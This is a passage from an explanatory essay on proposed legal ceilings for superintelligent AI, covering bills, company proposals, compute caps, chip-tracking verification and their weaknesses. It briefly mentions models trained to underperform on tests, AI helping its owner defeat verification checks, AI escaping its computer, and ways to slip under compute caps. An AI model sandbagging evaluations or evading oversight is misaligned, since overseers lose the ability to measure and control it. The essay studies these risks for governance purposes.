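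The bill's pause would instead apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ computational operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a model during the pause, or deploy one that was still unreleased. OpenAI could therefore keep selling a model it had already released but could not retrain it, even to stop it from helping hackers. The company would have to filter the model's answers or withdraw the model. An exception for safety repairs would allow such retraining, but it would also give companies a reason to describe every improvement as a repair.

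The pause would end when the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that a company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before deployment. Few government departments are fully staffed, so a president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty. The president would also appoint the department's head, so a president who disliked the law could choose someone who would raise the threshold until the law covered nothing.

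According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the proposed law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who don't make the decisions would face a ten-year ban from the industry. The government could dissolve an offending company and seize its assets, and the department could order a dangerous system off the internet or have it disabled.

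The word "recklessly" matters to a developer whose new model is more capable than expected. A person is reckless, roughly, if they know of a serious risk and ignore it. A developer who had good evidence that a new model would stay within the legal limit, but was wrong, would probably avoid prison, though the department could still destroy the model. A developer who skipped the tests would be in a much worse position.

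Both bills are still in committee, one in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the other in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, but Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the House bill, asked her party to make a pause and a ban its first priority.

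The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, because bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. If the new Congress passed the ban, Trump could veto it, and two thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. The bill would require new models to be licensed before release, which his Executive Order 14409 rules out.

### Whether the ban would cover an upload

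The American bill might leave the same gap that the company in Bradley and Saad's story exploited. Neither the sponsors' summary nor their press releases mention uploads, and several parts of the bill would be hard to apply to one.

The ban covers artificial intelligence systems. A federal law of 2020 defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". If a court applied that definition, an upload's owner could argue that the upload pursues its own objectives, as the person it was copied from did. The government could reply that the upload is a program running on a machine and does whatever work its owner assigns. This argument seems stronger for an upload that does office work for a company than for one that lives as it likes.

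Suppose the court decided that an upload is an AI system. A copy of an ordinary person, running at ordinary speed, would match but not exceed human performance, so it would fall outside the first part of the definition. That would be much harder to argue for a copy running a thousand times faster, or for a thousand copies working together. But even a single copy at ordinary speed could deceive people, and it might be able to do AI research if the original person was a programmer, so the precursor rule would forbid almost any upload of a competent adult.

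The pause is harder to apply to uploads because technicians create them by scanning a brain, not by training. Any training used to fill gaps in the scan would count. An upload also keeps learning as it runs, and a regulator might count that as training. By the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, an emulation that includes only the firing of neurons and the state of their connections needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, so it would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. An emulation that also includes the currents inside each neuron needs 10²² operations per second and would reach that total in under 17 minutes.

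Aguirre's cap on running speed raises a similar problem. At 10²⁰ operations per second, the simpler emulation could run at a hundred times human speed, but the more detailed one could run at most at a hundredth of human speed. The cap would thus favour the crude copies, which people have the least reason to trust.

The department would also supervise the destruction of any illegally built superintelligence. If the system was a faithful upload, officials might be killing a person for having been copied. A government that wants to allow uploads, or to forbid them humanely, would need separate rules for them.

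### Limits proposed by the companies and the White House

OpenAI published a proposal on 30 November 2026. Its first principle is to set "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its second is that developers should pass each new threshold of ability only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. As in Pachocki's post, the main measure would be perplexity, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor the models.

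OpenAI didn't give a number for the limits or name a body to enforce them. It conceded that interpreting the standards will require some judgement, but didn't say whose. If the companies interpret the standards themselves, each will have an incentive to judge its own safeguards sufficient. If a government does, OpenAI is asking for something closer to the licensing in the Sanders bill than its wording suggests.

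The limits would also rise as people become more capable. This may not keep AI close to people, because much of any growth in human ability in the next few years will probably come from using AI. A lawyer who can do three times as much work with an AI assistant is more capable in one sense, and if that counts, every improvement in AI would help justify the next one.

OpenAI has a good reason to want a shared rule. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A rule that covered every developer would remove that disadvantage. OpenAI also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, and that every leading developer should make the same commitment.

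On the same day, Amodei published an outline for legislation to slow recursive self-improvement. He rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. His aim overlaps with that of the American bill, whose sponsors also want to stop AI from developing new AI in place of people. But Amodei would limit only the pace of progress and set no cap on the level AI finally reaches. If AI research that would otherwise take one year took three, society would gain two years to prepare for the same systems.

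A slowdown should appeal to someone who thinks researchers could learn to control superintelligence in a few more years, since it provides that time and gives up little. Someone who thinks the problem will take decades, or has no solution, needs a ceiling. Both companies expect to profit from more capable AI, which is a reason to examine their proposals carefully but doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

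The White House has taken a still lighter approach. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures do not limit what a company may build.

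The accord's title refers to AI in general. A week earlier, Trump had announced at the United Nations that American government documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super", as Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. The bill has its own definition, so the new name wouldn't change what it forbids. But voters might mistake a ban on superintelligence for a ban on ChatGPT, or an accord on superintelligence for an agreement to limit it.

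| Proposal | What it limits | Level | How long | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Computation to train and run AI | 10²⁷ operations; 10²⁰ per second | Until developers can guarantee safety | Governments | Strict liability for the riskiest systems |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | No number | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Not stated | None stated |
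| MIRI's draft agreement | Training computation and some research | 10²⁴ operations | Until development is safe | An international body | In the last resort, military force |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence and its precursors | Exceeds people in most domains, or has a listed ability | Permanently | A new federal department | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Training, modifying and deploying advanced models | 10²⁵ operations, adjusted yearly | Until the department has staff and rules | The same department | Also severe, up to prison |
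| OpenAI | How far AI exceeds people | No number | Limits rise over time | "Society" | None stated |

### What a ceiling would cost

Opponents of a ceiling argue that it would delay medical and scientific discoveries that only very capable AI could make. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he also hopes AI will bring "medical breakthroughs". The threshold gives him some support, because the largest published biology models of 2024 and 2025 took around 10²⁴ operations to train, too few for the pause to have applied to them. The precursor rule might still apply, because a model that helps scientists design a useful virus may also help someone design a weapon.

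Aguirre replies more generally that much of the best scientific AI is narrow, and he would give researchers such tools instead of replacing them. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way and calls the delay "a real cost". But he thinks people lose little by waiting, because they can build superintelligence later if it proves safe, and almost everyone will still receive the benefits.

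About 60 million people die every year. Suppose a ceiling lasted ten years, and superintelligence would otherwise have prevented a tenth of the deaths in that time. Then 60 million people would die because of the ceiling. With about 8.2 billion people alive, it would save as many lives if it lowered the risk of human extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented half the deaths, the risk would have to fall by nearly 4 points. The length of the ceiling and the shares of deaths prevented are invented, and the calculation ignores future generations, which would make the case for waiting much stronger. Still, on either assumption, a person who puts the risk from superintelligence at 10 percent or more and thinks a delay could remove most of it should accept the ceiling, while a person who puts the risk at a tenth of a percent should not.

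The argument that people can wait supports a temporary ceiling better than a permanent one. Sanders and Casar set no condition for lifting their ban, unlike the signatories of the 2025 statement. A later Congress could repeal it, but even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, supporters of repeal would need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, while opponents would only have to prevent a vote.

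A ceiling at human level would do little for people who fear losing their jobs to AI, because an AI that matches a worker's abilities can replace that worker. Aguirre expects fewer wholesale replacements under his plan, but he still expects large job losses over several years and suggests some form of universal basic income or assets.

A ceiling might also give more power to the few companies that can get a charter. Aguirre would restrict the publication of powerful models as well, because users can strip the safeguards from any model they can download. But he argues that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, either in the company or government that controlled it or in the machine itself. He also proposes remedies, such as publicly owned AI and assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. These might help, but a ceiling would not create them by itself, and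 the American bill is mainly about safety.

Critics also complain that a legal definition would be out of date within a few years. The bill's sponsors partly answer this by letting the department adjust the computation threshold annually, though companies can lobby officials to relax any adjustable limit. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, combines licences based on computing power with bans on particular abilities, such as improving other AI or escaping from the computer on which a system runs. Such bans should stay relevant for longer, because an AI that escapes is dangerous however much computation its training took. But regulators would have to test for each ability and update the tests regularly.

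### Rivals who continue

The most important objection in Washington is that other countries would not pause. In the week the bill appeared, Trump said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and he has denounced what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department and the State Department seek such an agreement, and it endorses export controls, which would make it harder for other countries to obtain the necessary chips. It would not delay the American pause until either was in place.

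The strength of this objection depends on whether the winner of the race could control what it had built. If it could, a country that stopped alone would be handing its rival enormous power, but otherwise winning would be no better than losing. Aguirre thinks the winner would not have control, and says that the United States and China are racing to determine which of them superintelligence takes over first. Sanders likewise argues that if the companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

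Trump claims that America leads China "by a lot". If he is right, a short American pause would use up part of the lead without immediately putting China ahead, and the government could negotiate during that time. A permanent ban would eventually use up any lead. ControlAI's plan addresses this by starting with national laws and then adding international institutions. It aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years.

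Some people who want limits also think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He wants Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an agreement that each side can verify and enforce. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for a US-China agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. That would be easier to negotiate than a ban and would give each country some experience of inspecting the other.

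The sponsors reject the suggestion that companies should set their own limits. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". He and Sanders point out that OpenAI and Meta promised in 2025 to halt development if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and that Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, Semafor reported, and would now continue development if it had no significant lead over a competitor. A company whose restraint depends on its rivals has much the same reason as a country to want a rule that covers them too. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

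## Whether a ceiling could be enforced

A ceiling works only if somebody can tell when a company or country has exceeded it. Nobody can measure a model's ability directly, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Computer chips are easier to track, so most proposals limit training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can block the sale of advanced chips, and a law can define the limit as a number of operations.

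The chips also come from very few factories. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could therefore count nearly every new AI chip before it reached a buyer.

### Finding the chips and watching them

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and making sure monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden. MIRI's draft agreement is meant to do all three, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps.

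Owners would first declare their chips. Intelligence agencies would compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use, satellite images and reports from whistleblowers. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A register would track each new chip from the factory to one of these buildings. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, at least at first, and would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they couldn't tell what a machine was doing, they could have it switched off.

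Rough arithmetic supports the limit of 16, strict as it looks. If an H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand would need a month, and 10,000 less than three days.

Governments and companies already use some of these checks, while others have only been proposed. The ratings below mostly follow Ansari, who reviewed twenty mechanisms.

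| Check | How it works | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers declare large training runs | In use, but governments rely on the companies' own figures |
| Cloud records | Providers log who rents which chips and for how long | In use for billing; misses privately owned chips |
| Export controls | Governments refuse to let advanced chips go to some countries | In use; some chips still arrive through third countries |
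| Inspection | People visit data centres, sometimes without notice | Possible now, but slow and labour-intensive |
| Location checks | A chip answers a coded signal, and the delay limits how far away it can be | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Meters and licences in chips | A chip counts its operations, or stops when its permission expires | No working prototype suited to enforcement |
| Proof of training | A developer saves snapshots of a model so that others can replay parts of its training | Early research |

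The checks a treaty between rivals needs most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and another four years to get them into enough machines. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track their operations, but the company designed these for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could probably tamper with them.

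Researchers have tried a few of the methods on a small scale. Programs that analyse power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, across ten types of model, when the owner was cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) makes a start on this, with recordings of the electrical current drawn by an Nvidia H200 that include training hidden inside work declared as serving a finished model. However, the recordings cover one chip in a laboratory, while a data centre can have 100,000. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all the traffic in and out of a group of chips in a way two hostile governments could both trust, but so far it is only a schematic design.

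Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for a hundred secret sites with 10,000 chips each, though most of the missing chips are probably scattered among small owners.

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a small building. One program for finding data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has the kind of cooling found on a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with as many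 as 100,000 chips, although one that large would be hard to conceal. Their analysis uses public information, so intelligence agencies may do better. Still, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding rogue data centres. It also warns that highly capable AI might help its owner defeat the checks.

### A threshold that keeps falling

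The main weakness of a compute cap is that developers need less computation every year to reach the same ability. If the requirement starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C = C₀ / gᵗ

An ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would occupy 10,000 H100s for about a month, and a cluster of that size is just large enough for satellites to find. The table shows what the same ability would take five years later, and how soon 100 chips could do the work in a month.

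| Yearly fall (g) | Operations after five years | Hardware that would be enough | Years until 100 H100s suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 × 10²² | 40 H100s for a month | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | One H100 for five weeks | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | One H100 for three days | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | One H100 for two hours | 1.5 |

Estimates of g differ enormously. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that by 2019 developers could match a 2012 photograph-recognition program with 44 times less computation, or about 1.7 times less each year. Ho and colleagues (2024) put the rate at about threefold a year, using models from 2012 to 2023 and counting only pretraining. Scher and colleagues rely on that figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes direct comparisons of newer models with older ones of the same ability,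 which give rates from twofold to 400-fold a year. The median is about tenfold, but the paper's authors consider the method quite unreliable.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year for models released from 2023 to 2025, counting training after pretraining. Its author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, but thinks anything from twofold to 200-fold is plausible. This is the right measure for enforcement, since a cheat would mostly be matching what other developers had already done. The estimate is probably too high, though, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests, and many of them reason for longer when they run, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

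Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of the yearly gain in the efficiency of AI methods, which run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and settles on tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50. It treats even the tenfold figure as a little suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough for that. The rate in the bottom row of the table is even harder to believe. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the hardware a violator needs would shrink from a site that satellites can see to one that fits in a shipping container in little more than four years.

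To hold ability constant, governments would have to lower the cap every year and inspect smaller and smaller sites. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much electricity. Eventually the inspectors would have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anybody could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

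They would therefore restrict research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also discusses checking that declared chips run only methods that are already known or unrelated to frontier AI. But people can come up with new ideas without a data centre, and a single idea can matter a lot. The transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of progress. A ban on new algorithms might also miss the main source of the savings, because the Epoch writer thinks most of them come from better training data. Inspectors would find it hard to tell when someone writing good mathematics exercises is doing forbidden research.

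A cap might slow this progress even without a ban on research. Some methods help much more in large models than in small ones. In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that some improvements do nothing in small models or even make them worse. Developers who could train only small models would have trouble discovering such methods and would gain less from those they knew. This suggests that past rates exaggerate how fast the threshold would fall under a cap, though nobody has measured by how much.

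Anthropic's policy framework would first apply to developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, but according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company would review the criteria every year and eventually move to thresholds based on ability. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei now prefers such thresholds to caps on computation, though he proposes no values. Tests of ability don't go out of date as training becomes more efficient, but they bring back all the difficulties of measuring ability. They also work only on models that a developer hands over, so inspectors looking for a hidden project would still have to look for chips.

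### More ability from the same training

A cap on training also misses abilities that developers add later, for example by letting a model reason for longer. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or two per parameter. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning then take 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, and a thousand attempts at the same problem take 2 × 10¹⁸. That is a five-millionth of a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so a company could do this for every hard problem it had without coming near the cap.

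Another way is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance and took about 3 percent of the computation. If that ratio held for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the smaller model would need only 3 × 10²³, which is within MIRI's limit for new models. Ansari adds that developers can further train or enlarge an existing model in steps that each stay under the threshold. MIRI's draft partly closes this gap with a separate, lower cap of 10²³ operations on the further training of existing models.

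Distillation needs a teacher model, and a ceiling that everyone obeyed would prevent new teachers above it. But strong teachers already exist, and anyone can download some of them. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, by the estimates Scher and colleagues use. Both exceed the draft's cap for new models. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall or count the copies, so a ceiling can't be much lower in practice than the best model already published. This favours acting early, and it gives anyone who wants a strict ceiling a strong reason to stop the publication of powerful models first.

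### Limits on running, and what they mean for uploads

MIRI's draft mainly restricts training and would let people keep using today's models. Inspectors would then have to check whether chips are training something new, which is fairly simple. Scher and colleagues say this works only if the agreement takes effect before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. After that, governments would have to control use as well, and inspectors would have to look at what the models were doing, which is much more intrusive.

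A training cap is therefore better for preventing superintelligence than for keeping AI's total power near human level. A company with one legal, human-level model could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Caps on running speed are meant to prevent this. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at full speed, and he would require a licence starting at 10¹⁸. ControlAI's plan sets both thresholds ten times lower. But to limit copies, such a cap has to cover all of an owner's machines together, so it will also apply to ordinary businesses that run many harmless programs.

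A cap on the computing power used to run AI would also apply to uploads. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, the lowest of the estimates given earlier, an emulated brain would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That would be thirty times MIRI's cap if a regulator counted the upload's ordinary life as training. Even if it were not counted as training, one upload running at normal speed would need a licence under Aguirre's plan. It would also need about 1,000 H100s. MIRI's draft sets a limit of 16 outside monitored buildings, so the upload would have to live in one.

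To rerun a sample of an upload's declared work, inspectors would have to make a second copy of the person live through part of a day again. A chip that stops when its licence expires would also stop the person running on it. Cameras and power meters would be less objectionable, but they might not distinguish an upload from an AI in training, since both change as they run.

A government that favoured uploads could exempt them, but it would need a way to prove that an exempt machine really contained a copied brain, since companies would have a strong incentive to claim that theirs did. It would also have to keep the exemption separate from the falling threshold. If governments cut a running cap of 10²⁰ to a third of its level each year to keep pace with better software, the cap would fall below 10¹⁸ in a little over four years, and even a single upload at normal speed would be illegal.

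### The temptation to go slightly over

A company would rarely need to break a ceiling by much. If all its rivals stop at the same level, a model that is a little better can win most of the customers. Let G be what the company gains if nobody notices, L what it loses if it is caught, and p the chance of being caught. Cheating pays if

(1 − p)G > pL, or p < G / (G + L)

For example, if a slightly better model would earn an extra $5 billion and the penalty L is worth $20 billion, cheating pays only when the chance of getting caught is below 20 percent. If L is $5 billion, cheating pays when the chance is below 50 percent. Prison for executives raises L considerably, because they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

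Small breaches are also the hardest to prove. If inspectors can measure a training run only to within 20 percent, a company can exceed the limit by 20 percent and claim measurement error. If the limit then rises each year to match what companies are doing, it will be about six times as high after ten years. Regulators could set the legal limit well below the level they fear and punish small breaches as well as large ones.

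Countries are harder to punish than companies. MIRI's last resort, destroying hardware by force, isn't a believable threat against the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons. Verification between the two would work mainly by reassuring each side. A government that would prefer both sides to stop may still cheat if it thinks the other is cheating, but if it expects to discover a secret project in time to respond, it can safely wait.

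The time available to intervene depends on the chips that remain. Suppose a country openly expels the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. The data centre would pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁵ in three days, but it would need more than nine months to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷. Nobody knows which of these totals would produce a dangerous model. If one of the smaller totals is enough, inspection gives almost no warning. Scher and colleagues concede that the existing chips may leave too little time to intervene, and that dismantling them and the factories that make them could extend the warning to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI.

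Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown limited to the United States would slow China as well, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This is right to the extent that they learn from American models, and it means a unilateral pause would give up less of the American lead than it seems. But the pause would not stop a Chinese company that had caught up and had its own chips.

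The chips that make verification possible are also central to the rivalry between the United States and China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not squander it. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while the two countries coordinate on safety. China may see this as an offer to make its temporary disadvantage permanent and accept foreign inspections as well. It might ask for chips in return for joining an agreement, and the United States would have to decide how much of its lead to give up for inspections.

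China is only one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer matters because better verification could ease the worry that others would cheat, but it wouldn't persuade someone who doesn't want to stop even if rivals complied.

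In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends using the government's AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify a limit. This would be useful even if the two countries agreed on no limit for years, because the verification hardware takes years to develop and won't be ready when they sign unless work starts well before then.

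### What companies have done by themselves

Companies have now paused often enough to give some evidence about restraint without enforcement. The formula for cheating would predict Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, because a company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping but removes only part of the danger.

OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, but it launched GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so the disadvantage was evidently bearable. With shared verification, a company in that position would know whether its rivals were also holding back, and companies could start exchanging this information without waiting for a treaty.

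Anthropic then postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Diario TI, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company's voluntary measures were experiments, not permanent commitments. Six weeks is about a quarter of the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated, so the sacrifice isn't trivial. But Anthropic chose the delay's length and timing, and could easily reverse it.

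Critics think Anthropic's proposals for everyone else are too weak. Amodei suggests that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei also says that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies alone, and he wants legally binding rules.

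Voluntary inspection has also had problems. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the access an employee has, but Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have not received all of it, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets. A rival government that distrusts its inspectors would presumably object to full access much more than a company that invited them.

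### Nuclear weapons and edited embryos

Nuclear arms control is the most commonly cited precedent for a ceiling on AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of nuclear material, inspects plants, installs cameras, tests dust for traces of forbidden work and studies satellite images. These measures don't make cheating impossible, and Ansari argues that AI controls should aim for the same standard, under which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors will find. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, although dozens more have the technical ability to build them.

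Nuclear controls have also failed at times. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Both countries were poor and had few allies, yet other countries did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb.

The comparison with nuclear controls is weakest on the threshold, which is falling for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount has hardly changed in decades. The computation needed for a given AI ability may fall threefold a year. If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell that fast, 33 grams would be enough after five years, and no inspector could keep track of it. A stolen model, unlike plutonium, can also be copied and sent over the internet. Power stations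 use uranium far less enriched than a bomb requires, but the same AI chips can do permitted and forbidden work on the same day. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, whereas a ceiling on AI would most constrain the countries and companies that are ahead.

The restraint on editing human embryos that will become children needed much less enforcement. Many countries forbid it, and most scientists in the field have held back although the tools are cheap and widely available. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No inspector caught him beforehand, so the rule had depended on researchers not wanting to break it.

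That is encouraging for anyone who hopes a strong norm can limit a technology without constant surveillance, but He Jiankui had little to gain. There was no large market for edited children, no army wanted them, and it will take decades to learn how the girls turn out. A company that trains a model above the ceiling, by contrast, can start selling it within weeks.
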